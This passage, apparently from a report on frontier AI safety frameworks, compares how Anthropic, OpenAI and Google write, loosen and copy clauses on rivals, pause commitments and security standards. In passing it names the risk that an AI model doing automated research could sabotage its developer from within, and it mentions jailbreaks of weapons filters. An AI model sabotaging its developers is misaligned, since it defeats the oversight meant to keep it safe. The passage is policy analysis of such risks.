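That condition becomes easier to meet as the rival becomes more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival's model creates a 10% chance of catastrophe in a year, and OpenAI's model adds a separate 0.1% chance with full safeguards or 0.6% with weaker ones. Weakening the safeguards makes OpenAI's model six times as likely to cause a catastrophe, but it raises the overall chance only from 10.1% to 10.5%, which OpenAI might not consider a meaningful increase.

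OpenAI's framework also lets rivals influence its decisions less visibly. When its safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of how well other companies protect similar models. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge formal adjustments under the competitor clause, but this assessment is part of the ordinary review, so weak safeguards elsewhere could make the advisers more lenient without any announcement.

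### How the clauses compare

The frameworks differ in what a rival has to do, what the company may do in response, and what it owes the public.

| Framework | What rivals do | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 1.0 (2023) | Threaten an imminent global catastrophe, as a reckless rogue state might | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Consult governments; make the case public where possible |
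| Anthropic, RSP 2.0 (2024) | Pass a threshold, or come close, without equivalent safeguards, creating a serious risk | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk; press the US government to act |
| Meta (2025) | Already offer the same dangerous help | Give its own model a lower rating, because the help is not unique | None needed, since the effect comes from the definition |
| OpenAI, PF version 2 (2025) | Develop or release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards in that area | The four listed above |
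| Anthropic, RSP 3.4 (2026) | Fail to show strong safety measures in a close race | Continue without meeting its recommendations for the industry | Explain the decision in a Risk Report; in some cases, get approval from the board and Trust |
| Google, FSF 3.1 (2026) | Protect similar models less well, or offer the same ability with weaker safeguards | Take this into account when judging whether security is adequate and risk acceptable | Google's own approval process |

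OpenAI's clause appeared six months after Anthropic's footnote. Both set a strict rule and allow an exception if a rival is careless. OpenAI's conditions are tighter, because it must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and avoid meaningfully increasing risk, whereas Anthropic's footnote set no minimum for its safeguards. But Anthropic promised to lobby for regulation, which OpenAI's clause does not require.

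None of the clauses specifies how a company would learn what safeguards a rival has. OpenAI's "rigorously confirm" sets the highest standard of proof, which could make its clause hard to use, since labs keep many of their safeguards secret.

### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic based the 2026 rewrite on a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. The argument in RSP 3.0 has four steps:

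1. The danger to society depends on every developer's models, and one company controls only its own.
2. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.
3. The careful company then loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
4. A pause by one company could therefore leave the world less safe.

The fourth step follows only if Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes other companies' models much safer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Anthropic's models add 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe and its rivals' models add 9. A pause would remove Anthropic's 1 point, so continuing is safer only if Anthropic's research and example cut the rivals' 9 points by more than 1. Anthropic gives no estimate of this effect.

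The argument also depends on the assumption that rivals would carry on as before. GovAI suggests they might not, because a pause that set Anthropic back would be a credible signal that it took the danger seriously, and could prompt others to act. In the assurance game, one company would be waiting in the hope of convincing the other to wait too.

When Anthropic announced the rewrite, it explained why it had become less hopeful about this. In 2023 it had expected that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, it would apply safeguards, and the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to do the same.

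In practice, Anthropic found itself in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also expected the next set of safeguards to be much harder for one company to achieve. A pause might therefore be long, and Anthropic would struggle to convince anyone else that it was necessary.

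Another problem with the old policy, GovAI points out, is that it gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so would lead to a costly pause. This is a serious argument for separating risk assessment from automatic penalties. It is also awkward for Anthropic, because it implies that financial pressure could distort the company's judgements about risk. The same pressure could affect how it judges its competitors under the new rules.

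Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was not at Anthropic when it made the original promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a long critique of the change, Mowshowitz describes Karnofsky as opposed to binding commitments in general. In Mowshowitz's summary, Karnofsky thinks that companies know too little about the future to choose such commitments well, and that Anthropic had come to regret some of its own. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic should slow down just because it cannot prevent the theft of its models, even if those models can dramatically speed up AI research.

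Sam Bowman, who works at Anthropic, defended the revision more cautiously. He said the company had misjudged how the political environment would look by 2026 and was now trying to work out which firm commitments would have the most influence. He thought the new commitments still had "some heft" because outsiders could verify more of them.

### What the critics object to

Many of the sharpest critics did not want Anthropic to keep the promise regardless of the consequences. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. He would like Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but thought the RSP would be a strange reason to do so. He complained that Anthropic should never have published the promise and should answer for breaking it.

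Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, a reference to Odysseus, who had himself tied up so that he could not give in to the Sirens. He said some employees also told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Both claims are his recollections of private conversations.

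In one public exchange, someone complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the bold sentence from page two. After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, and had not claimed that they would never move. His words can be read that way, but a person deciding whether to trust Anthropic would probably have taken them as reassurance that the company would stop at those lines.

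Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change early instead of waiting until a pause was due. He still thinks the company broke promises that people had relied on, and that it now has "no commitments, only statements of intent". He expects the broken promises to make it harder for labs and governments to trust one another. He also expects the rewrite to encourage companies that never wanted to slow down, because a lab known for caution has now endorsed the argument for racing.

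Mowshowitz's description goes too far, because Anthropic still promises to publish Risk Reports, not to weaken its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and to delay in the two situations described above. Anthropic could revise these promises too, but that was also true of the old ones. The description is fairer of the most expensive measures, such as protection against theft by states, which Anthropic now only recommends.

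Researchers at GovAI viewed the rewrite negatively at first but became more positive. They worried mainly that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing such a model in breach of a pause commitment would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. Acknowledging an unacceptable risk in a Risk Report, and justifying the release there, would attract less attention.

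GovAI was less worried about this because it had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and it knew about the exception in footnote 18. It was also reassured by the Risk Reports, which cover some models used only inside the company and explain why Anthropic decided to proceed.

They compared three options:

- Anthropic could keep the promise, pause when necessary and fall behind.
- It could keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, which would give it a reason to understate how much risk its own models added.
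- It could drop the promise, explain why and introduce new measures.

GovAI preferred the third option, but the objection to the second also applies to the new policy. Anthropic can still justify a release by arguing that its models add little to the overall risk, so it has a reason to understate how much they add. The new policy deals with this through disclosure and, when the argument plays a major role, approval by the board and Trust.

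### Was the promise always conditional?

Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders saw the rewrite as a broken commitment, and Habryka considers the old text plainly unconditional. GovAI instead concludes that all of Anthropic's old commitments were "conditional in principle". Whether they were conditional depends on which version of the framework one reads.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not meet its own safety standards, even if it had to stop alone. A footnote specifically ruled out rivals' dangerous models as an excuse for not pausing. The only exception involving rivals was for a situation close to a global emergency.

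From October 2024, the promise was conditional, because footnote 18 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards in response to a competitor's behaviour. Critics who describe the 2025 policy as an absolute promise have overlooked this exception, which was easy to miss because Anthropic put it in a footnote and left it out of the summary.

Anthropic did not use the footnote in 2026, so the footnote does not settle the argument in its favour. The exception applied only if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In RSP 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It instead removed the promise in advance, using its general power to revise the policy.

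The old exception, footnote 18, let Anthropic follow a careless rival across a threshold, but RSP 3.0 lets it cross first, as Mowshowitz points out. The new promise to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead limits this, but it does not apply if a competitor is close behind.

Habryka concedes that the RSP always allowed revisions. But RSP 1.0 described most expected updates as "incremental", such as adding a safety level or adjusting a test. Removing the pause commitment was a much larger change than that wording suggested.

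### What a promise can do if its maker can rewrite it

No outside authority could hold Anthropic to the RSP, so its force came from the harm Anthropic would suffer by breaking it. A company that abandons a public promise may lose the trust of staff, customers and governments. It will tend to keep the promise when doing so would hurt it less than losing that trust.

Suppose a company would lose trust worth 50 units by abandoning its promise to stop. If waiting a month for a missing safeguard would lose it 20 units, the company waits. If the safeguard would take two years and the delay would lose it 500 units, the company rewrites the policy. The promise therefore restrains the company only in the first case, although the danger may be greater in the second.

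Anthropic's account fits this pattern. The company says the RSP pushed it to develop better filters against weapons requests, and it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost. It withdrew the promise when it expected the next safeguards to cost far more. One company's history cannot prove the rule, and Anthropic might have built good filters anyway. But withdrawing the promise later does not mean it had no effect.

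Breaking a promise also harms a lab more when people took the promise seriously. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic benefited when its employees described the RSP as binding, because this won support from people who might otherwise have opposed the company. If so, changing the RSP should have hurt the company more.

A company that has broken one promise may find the next one easier to break, because fewer people believed it. Ruben Bloom, another critic quoted by Mowshowitz, said that Anthropic employees had told him in 2022 that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. When Anthropic abandoned that position, the RSP became the new reason to trust it. Mowshowitz acknowledges that Anthropic may never have formally made the earlier promise, but says the company must have known that many people believed in it.

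This suggests that promises that require only modest sacrifices are the most likely to survive. GovAI proposes several that Anthropic could have added, including minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals and board approval before it releases models above a certain capability level. These would be easier to keep than a promise of an open-ended pause, but they would not prevent the board from releasing a dangerous model.

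If stopping would be very expensive for a company, someone outside it probably needs to enforce its promise to stop. Anthropic accepts much of this, and wrote in RSP 3.0 that, ideally, third parties would oversee all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. GovAI replied that, by this logic, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation than it was.

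## How each policy can be revised, and has been

Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in 2026 under its general power to revise the RSP, which it also uses to correct typing errors. The value of any promise in a framework therefore depends partly on who can change the text, how quickly, and whether outsiders find out in time to object.

### Who decides

**Anthropic.** The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the RSP, propose changes to it. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must record the differences in a changelog and publish the new version on or before the date it takes effect, so the public may first see a change that day.

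RSP 3.2 gave the Trust a larger role in April 2026. The Trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report, which Anthropic must arrange, although the review may be private. The Trust also approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. These powers do not cover changes to the RSP itself. If the board wanted to stop requiring Risk Reports, the RSP would oblige it to consult the Trust but not to get the Trust's approval.

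**OpenAI.** The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, oversees the PF. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework has more detailed rules on changes. Several senior people can propose one, including the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. The legal department runs the process. "Material" updates, a term OpenAI does not define, go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for following the EU's code of practice. Both receive the updates "for oversight", and OpenAI does not say whether either can refuse one. OpenAI must publish material changes and its reasons within 30 days after the update, the same limit as in California law.

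**Google** reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate or that staff are not following it. The "appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review the new version. Google does not identify these bodies or set itself a deadline for publishing changes.

| Document | Who proposes | Who decides | Who else takes part | What the public receives |
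|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Long-Term Benefit Trust, as adviser | New text and changelog by the effective date |
| OpenAI's PF | Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations | Leadership | Board committee, for oversight | Changelog in the document |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Several senior staff | Legal department runs the process | Board committee and OpenAI Ireland's board, for oversight | Changelog with reasons, up to 30 days after a material update |
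| Google's FSF | Not stated | Unnamed governance bodies review | Not stated | List of versions, with changes described only for 3.1 |

Anthropic leaves the fullest record of its revisions. It publishes redlines for RSP 2.2 and for each of the four versions that followed 3.0, but lists none for 2.0 or 3.0, the two largest revisions. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but readers most needed a guide to these two versions. The policy's changelog entry for 3.0 is two sentences long and refers readers to a blog post, which makes it shorter than the entry for 2.2, a revision that changed one footnote.

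Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report, including the new thresholds for biological weapons and automated research. Someone who reads only the Risk Reports would still learn of these changes, but after they had taken effect.

Google's revision record is the least detailed. It describes six changes in version 3.1, such as the new Tracked levels and a glossary, but gives only dates for the three earlier versions. Readers can compare the old texts to see what changed, but the record does not give Google's reasons.

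### How often the texts change

The table counts the days between published versions.

| Framework | Versions | Days between versions | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP | 9 | 392, 167, 44, 286, 37, 27, 27, 43 | 128 days |
| OpenAI's PF | 2 | 484 | 484 days |
| Google's FSF | 4 | 263, 230, 207 | 233 days |

Anthropic's average combines slow and fast periods. The four gaps between versions up to 3.0 averaged 222 days, and the next four averaged 34. The pace has since slowed, and by 2 December 2026 version 3.4 had been in force for 147 days, longer than any other version since the 3.0 rewrite.

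Google has revised its framework at shorter intervals each time, always well within its yearly deadline. OpenAI took 484 days to replace its first Preparedness Framework (PF), and version 2 was 490 days old when OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again. According to Constantin, most of the PF still dated from December 2023.

### Changes without a version number

A company can also change how its framework works without changing the text. For example, Google uses alert thresholds to warn that a model is approaching a Critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google can raise the threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the Critical level. It can also lower the threshold if models are improving faster than expected. Neither change would appear in the list of versions.

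In 2024, Anthropic moved the choice of dangerous-capability tests out of its policy. Under the first RSP, its board approved these tests in advance. Version 2.0 dropped this requirement because Anthropic's most accurate tests changed too often for board approval to be practical. Staff could then replace a weak test quickly, but they could also replace a demanding one without a new version of the RSP.

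Anthropic revises its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public safety goals, separately from the RSP. An archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, preserves the original wording of each goal that the company has completed or significantly altered. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set out to build an internal method that could find jailbreaks in its weapons filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined, with "moderate confidence" of succeeding by 1 January 2027. The archive shows that Anthropic met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties it had run between April and September, and removed the goal from the Roadmap 13 days later.

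The archive keeps the old wording and target date, so a reader can check whether Anthropic met a goal or made it easier. But Anthropic wrote both the goal and the assessment, and once it removes a completed goal, the Roadmap no longer commits it to keep performing at that level. The RSP still includes this particular goal among Anthropic's plans for models that can automate research.

### Learning and drift

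Frequent revision can be a sign that a company is learning and correcting its mistakes. Nobody had written a frontier safety framework before 2023, and the first ones were bound to contain errors. Anthropic took only 37 days to clarify the ambiguous research threshold in RSP 3.0. It revised the same threshold again in July and admitted that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Small, well-explained changes can also produce drift, a gradual loosening that nobody chose as a whole. If each of eight revisions removes 5% of a policy's remaining protection, no single change looks serious, but together they leave only about 66% of the original protection (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66).

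A company can loosen its safety framework over time without acting in bad faith. Staff notice when a rule is too strict because it delays a launch or takes up researchers' time, and they ask whether it is necessary. If a rule is too weak, it may inconvenience nobody until something goes wrong. So even if the first version had as many rules that were too weak as too strict, a company that fixed the mistakes it noticed would mostly loosen its rules.

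Repeated loosening does not prove drift either, because a company may have set its first rules too strictly on purpose. Anthropic says it first treated a model's ability to copy itself as a trigger for stronger safeguards because it wanted some threshold in place while it studied the danger. If so, relaxing that threshold after further study was what the company had planned. Outsiders can best distinguish learning from drift by asking what evidence prompted a change, and whether the company also tightens rules it could easily have met.

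Some of Anthropic's changes pass the second test. For example, RSP 3.4 added a rule on disclosing redactions that Anthropic's previous Risk Report already met. The rule therefore required little change, but it made it harder for Anthropic to drop a voluntary practice without anyone noticing.

### October 2024: the rules that Anthropic missed

When it published RSP 2.0, Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four ways in which it had fallen short.

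| Requirement in RSP 1.0 | What happened | What Anthropic did next |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate models every three months | It finished the latest evaluations three days late | Extended the interval to six months and defined it more clearly |
| Test for autonomy with placeholder tasks named in the policy | It used other tasks without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required | Removed the ambiguity |
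| Test models thoroughly | Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities | Began tracking such gaps |
| Show a sixfold safety margin below each threshold | Tests in one area were not designed to establish the margin | Replaced the figure with informal estimates |

The third lapse matters most for the quality of the results. The tests left out techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers let the model try a task many times and keep its best answer, and prompting the model to reason step by step. Without them, a test can make a dangerous model look safer than it is. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had substantially underestimated the model, and said its internal report had disclosed the problem.

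Anthropic concluded that all four lapses had posed minimal risk, but that it needed to track compliance better and make its policies more flexible. It changed its practice to improve tracking. To make its policies more flexible, it rewrote the requirement that it had missed or might have missed for three of the four lapses.

Each of Anthropic's reasons was sensible on its own. A longer interval gave staff more time to improve their tests, and it believed the new autonomy tasks were better than the placeholders. Requiring a sixfold margin could create a false sense of precision if nobody could measure it reliably.

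But a three-day delay is weak evidence that the deadline needed a three-month extension. Anthropic could have moved to four months, or kept the three-month deadline and allowed short, documented delays. In RSP 3.4's example, effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing, grows ninefold a year. That works out to a factor of about 1.7 in three months and 3 in six. A longer wait between tests calls for a wider safety margin, yet Anthropic doubled the wait and dropped the fixed margin in the same revision. A fourfold increase in effective computing power would still trigger a full assessment, even if six months had not passed.

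Anthropic used a similar argument in July 2026. Its Risk Reports were supposed to describe the company's models and activities as of publication. Since version 3.4, they can describe them as of up to 30 days earlier, which Anthropic expects will make thorough reports easier to produce. A separate rule partly makes up for this by requiring an extra analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports.

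The self-review still supports the view that Anthropic was learning, because Anthropic published failures that outsiders would have struggled to find. It also shows how a policy can begin to drift toward weaker rules. Anthropic reconsidered the rules it had found hard to follow, and a review of missed requirements would not have identified any that were too easy.

### May 2025: insiders and the security standard

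Anthropic's RSP 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, changed which attackers the ASL-3 security standard had to stop from stealing model weights. Eight days later, the company applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time.

The earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning exceptionally skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new text excluded all state-compromised insiders and all other sophisticated insiders. Anthropic could then meet the standard without showing that it could stop either group from stealing a model's weights.

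Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two dangers that called for ASL-3 security:

- **Biological and chemical weapons.** The danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, was a likelier cause than theft. Few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risk.
- **Automated AI research.** The danger came mainly from a model sabotaging the company from within, which does not require anyone to steal it.

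The first argument is reasonable on likelihood but less complete on consequences. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak once it finds one, but it cannot take back weights that a thief has published. A single insider who stole and published the weights could therefore create the large group of users that Anthropic was worried about.

The second argument is weaker. Google recommends stronger security for models that accelerate AI research than for models that help with biological weapons, because a thief could use them to build still more capable systems. In RSP 3.4, Anthropic advises the industry that once AI can automate research, even malicious employees with the highest level of access should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. That advice applies to a more advanced model than the 2025 threshold did, so the two positions are compatible, but it shows that Anthropic considers insider theft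 relevant to such models.

Critics objected even more to the timing. People can press a company to improve a safety policy only if they see the policy before the company applies it. Eight days gave them little time to understand the change, and Anthropic's published reasons did not explain the timing. Nothing Anthropic published shows that it was unable to meet its own standard in time, though a company in that position would have had an obvious motive to narrow the standard.

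Late changes can be defended, because a company knows most about a danger, and about which safeguards address it, just before it has to act. An unbiased company would sometimes find then that its requirements were stricter than necessary, and a voluntary policy leaves that judgement to the company. But outsiders cannot easily tell an unbiased company from a biased one.

In 2026, OpenAI instead applied its old rule before replacing it. Two weeks after announcing its rewrite of the PF, the company used the existing text to rate its Astra model Critical for cyberattacks. It had expected to update the framework before a model became Critical, but did not.

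### Whether loosening is any harder than tightening

An upward ratchet would need a rule that makes it harder to weaken a framework than to strengthen it. None of the three companies has such a rule. At Anthropic, the same people propose, discuss and approve changes in either direction. OpenAI must give reasons for material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, but this requirement also covers improvements.

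Anthropic comes closest to such a rule in parts of the RSP that deal with safeguards and goals:

- For models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, it promises measures "equally or more robust" than its existing ones.
- It will "strive to avoid" making Roadmap goals less ambitious just because it cannot achieve them.
- When it departs from the safeguards described in a Risk Report, it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk.

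Only the first of these sets a firm minimum, and the board could delete it by the ordinary procedure. Google, by contrast, says it may adjust its recommended security levels as its understanding of the risks changes, and both of its examples would justify less security. In one, other companies' models have similar abilities and weaker protection. In the other, the benefits of releasing a model's weights openly outweigh the risks.

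A company could build a ratchet by requiring an outside body to approve any loosening. Anthropic already does something similar for the Risk Reports that need the Trust's approval. A company could also delay changes until the public had time to comment. With a 60-day notice period, RSP 2.2 would have taken effect on 13 July 2025, and Anthropic would have had to meet the earlier security standard in May, use interim measures or postpone the model.

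A ratchet also has drawbacks. A company that cannot easily weaken its commitments may promise less in the first place, and might never have written a sixfold safety margin into its policy. It could also have to keep using a test that researchers have since shown to be useless.

A rule that covered only loosening would also require someone to decide which changes count as loosening. Anthropic could have argued that the six-month testing interval was an improvement and needed no special approval. A notice period for every substantive change would avoid that dispute. It would delay improvements to the text too, but all three companies are already free to adopt stronger safeguards in practice before new text takes effect.

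## Who copied whom

A company may change its framework because a rival did so first, because both took the same advice, or because both ran into the same problem. Publication dates show which company published first. To establish copying, there must also be some sign that the second company used the first one's text, and no outside influence that explains the similarity equally well.

### The order of adoption

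The table tracks thirteen features, mainly across the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A feature is stricter if it adds a duty or covers another danger, and looser if it removes a duty or allows an exception. Lags are the months between the first company's version and each later adopter's, listed in the same order as the adopters.

| Feature | Direction | First | Later adopters | Lag |
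|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds that trigger safeguards | Stricter | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google, May 2024 | 3; 8 |
| Stronger security for more dangerous models | Stricter | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google, May 2024 | 3; 8 |
| Rules for models used inside the company | Stricter | Anthropic, by October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025; Google, September 2025 | At least 6; at least 11 |
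| Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | Stricter | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 | 6 |
| Manipulation as a listed danger | Stricter | OpenAI, December 2023 (removed April 2025) | Nvidia, by March 2025; Google, September 2025 | Up to 15; 21 |
| Safety cases | Stricter | Unclear | Anthropic and Google both use the method | Unclear |
| Company-wide risk reports | Stricter | Anthropic, February 2026 | Neither OpenAI nor Google | None |
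| Published outside review of those reports | Stricter | Anthropic, February 2026 | Neither OpenAI nor Google | None |
| Broad exception for careless rivals | Looser | Anthropic, October 2024 | Meta, February 2025; OpenAI, April 2025; Google, by April 2026 | 4; 6; up to 18 |
| Self-copying no longer triggers stronger safeguards | Looser | Anthropic, October 2024 | Google, February 2025; OpenAI, April 2025 | 4; 6 |
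| Strictest security becomes advice to the whole industry | Looser | Google, February 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 | 12 |
| Nuclear weapons leave the main list of dangers | Looser | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 | At least 10 |
| General pause commitment withdrawn | Looser | Anthropic, February 2026 | Neither OpenAI nor Google | None |

The first two rows describe a single event, because OpenAI and Google each adopted the whole if-then structure in one step. Anthropic counts this as a success for its RSP, and wrote in 2026 that both companies had adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months. The dates confirm the order, although "a few months" fits OpenAI's 90 days better than Google's 241.

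It is harder to tell who copied whom on safety cases. Anthropic describes the assessments it introduced in 2024 as "inspired by safety case methodologies", and Google now requires a safety case before it widely releases a model at a Critical level. But engineers in nuclear power and other hazardous industries were writing safety cases long before either company existed, so both could have borrowed the method from those industries.

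METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve published frameworks twice, in March and December. The March edition includes manipulation, or persuasion, among the dangers OpenAI lists but not among Google's, while the December edition includes it among Google's but not OpenAI's. Google was therefore not trying to keep pace with OpenAI's current text.

The features that no other lab has since adopted have had little chance to spread. OpenAI has not published a new version of its PF since April 2025, and Google has revised its framework only once since RSP 3.0 was published, 52 days afterward. That revision contains neither company-wide risk reports nor a duty to publish outside reviews. Google promises only to involve outside parties "where required or appropriate".

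Anthropic itself must obtain a published review only when a Risk Report covers a model past the company's automated research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out information that a safety researcher would need.

Anthropic has gone further in practice. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), in October 2026 it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluating Anthropic's work.

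### Traces in the wording

Google provides the most direct evidence that one lab read another's framework. A footnote in version 3.1 of its framework links to the documents behind the "broader conversation" that informed it. These are two Anthropic pages, one OpenAI page, METR's comparison, a British government guide and the publications of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. One of the two Anthropic pages describes Anthropic's compliance framework for California law, so Google was reading its rival's legal documents as well as its voluntary policy. But the footnote does not connect any clause of Google's framework to a particular source.

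Shared vocabulary is better evidence of what a company borrowed. Three cases stand out:

- **OpenAI and Anthropic.** In October 2024, Anthropic introduced a Capability Report and a Safeguards Report. Six months later, OpenAI introduced a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. Two companies could easily decide to document the same things, but they would be less likely to choose the same pair of names.
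- **Microsoft and OpenAI.** OpenAI's 2023 framework rated models low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, used the same four levels in February 2025. Its biological definitions also match. In both, a model is High if it helps an expert create a new threat, and Critical if that threat is "highly dangerous".
- **Amazon and Google.** Google had used the term "Critical Capability Levels" for nine months when Amazon published its "Critical Capability Thresholds".

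A borrowed feature can also outlast the original, as Microsoft's case shows. In April 2025, OpenAI removed the two lower levels and the rule that any help to an expert with a new biological threat counted as High. METR was still quoting both from Microsoft's framework in December.

The evidence of copying is weaker for the competitor clauses. OpenAI's clause resembles Anthropic's 2024 footnote in its basic design, but any company worried about careless rivals might write a similar exception.

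When Anthropic turned its strictest security standard into advice for the industry, it may have been following Google, which was already presenting its security levels that way for similar reasons. Both companies also refer to RAND's security scale, so some of their shared language comes from RAND.

### Advice, deadlines and shared staff

METR says that it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, before Anthropic published the first one. If so, Anthropic's rivals may have been following METR as much as they were following Anthropic. METR also publishes two frameworks that it calls illustrative, and offers to talk to labs that are considering a policy. Its advice could explain why frameworks share thresholds, tests and rules for stopping. It is less likely to explain why the two reports have matching names, or why Microsoft's levels closely match OpenAI's.

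If members of the Frontier Model Forum discuss ideas there before they publish, the first company to publish a clause may not have been the first to think of it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, two months before the first RSP, and it has published a brief on the components of a safety framework.

OpenAI published its first framework five months before the Seoul pledge, so the pledge cannot explain that one, but it could have influenced Google's and those that followed. The pledge gave companies a deadline and an agreed list of contents, which could have made their frameworks similar without any copying. It also gave them good reason to look at existing frameworks, so it may have led to copying too.

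METR's two comparisons initially seem to show that the other companies became stricter during 2025. The number of frameworks with each feature changed as follows.

| Feature | March 2025 | December 2025 | Companies added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment safeguards | 11 | 12 | Cohere |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Nvidia |
| Accountability measures | 10 | 12 | xAI, Nvidia |

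METR's list of frameworks shows updates only for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, so Cohere and Nvidia probably gained their marks because METR read the same text differently. Only xAI's two additions are likely to reflect a real change, since xAI replaced its draft in August. METR also removed xAI from the list of companies that say when they will test their models, so even xAI's changes did not all go in one direction.

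Staff can also carry ideas between companies. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and researchers have continued to move between the labs. Someone who helped write one framework could reproduce its structure elsewhere without anyone deciding to imitate a rival. This is plausible, but there is no good way to distinguish it from deliberate copying using the published texts.

### Amodei's argument

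On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). He made the announcement in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also explains why he thinks a careful company can improve its rivals.

Amodei does not mean that safe developers should build AI before unsafe ones do. He means that a company can show that responsible practices are possible and then use "market-like forces" to spread them. He describes three routes:

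1. The company publishes technical safety work, which others can adopt.
2. Its good practices attract talented people, and rivals match those practices to compete for them.
3. It publishes detailed analyses of risk, which help society to oversee the whole industry.

He describes recruitment in the most detail. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When candidates accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it works through many separate, uncoordinated decisions.

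Amodei accepts that competition also pulls standards down. He also acknowledges that the leading company has the most influence over its rivals but speeds up the field by staying in the lead. He thinks the strategy still works for a company that is behind, though less well.

The recruitment mechanism should favour practices that recruits can see and that burden a rival less than losing those recruits would. Published thresholds and reports fit both conditions well, while a long pause or protection against state hackers does not. A rival might also win the recruits back by publishing a similar document and changing little else, which is the problem researchers found with the chemical industry's voluntary code.

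Pressure from recruits could also work in reverse. If Anthropic drops a promise, job candidates who cared about it have less reason to prefer Anthropic, and rivals have less reason to make the same promise.

### The exchange with Nathan Calvin

Amodei had defended the strategy a month earlier, on 21 October, as Constantin reported in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (2026). He was answering Nathan Calvin, who heads strategy at Encode AI, an advocacy group. Critics had attacked Anthropic's draft federal AI bill after it leaked, and Calvin wrote on 19 October that Anthropic's response still failed to engage with the heart of the issue.

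Calvin gave nine examples of conduct he found hard to reconcile with Anthropic's image. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them and summarises Amodei's replies.

| Calvin's examples | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|
| A team designing Anthropic's own chips; computing deals worth $500 billion; Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research | Ordinary business, which began before he called for a slower pace |
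| RSP 3.0, which dropped the promise to stop; a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
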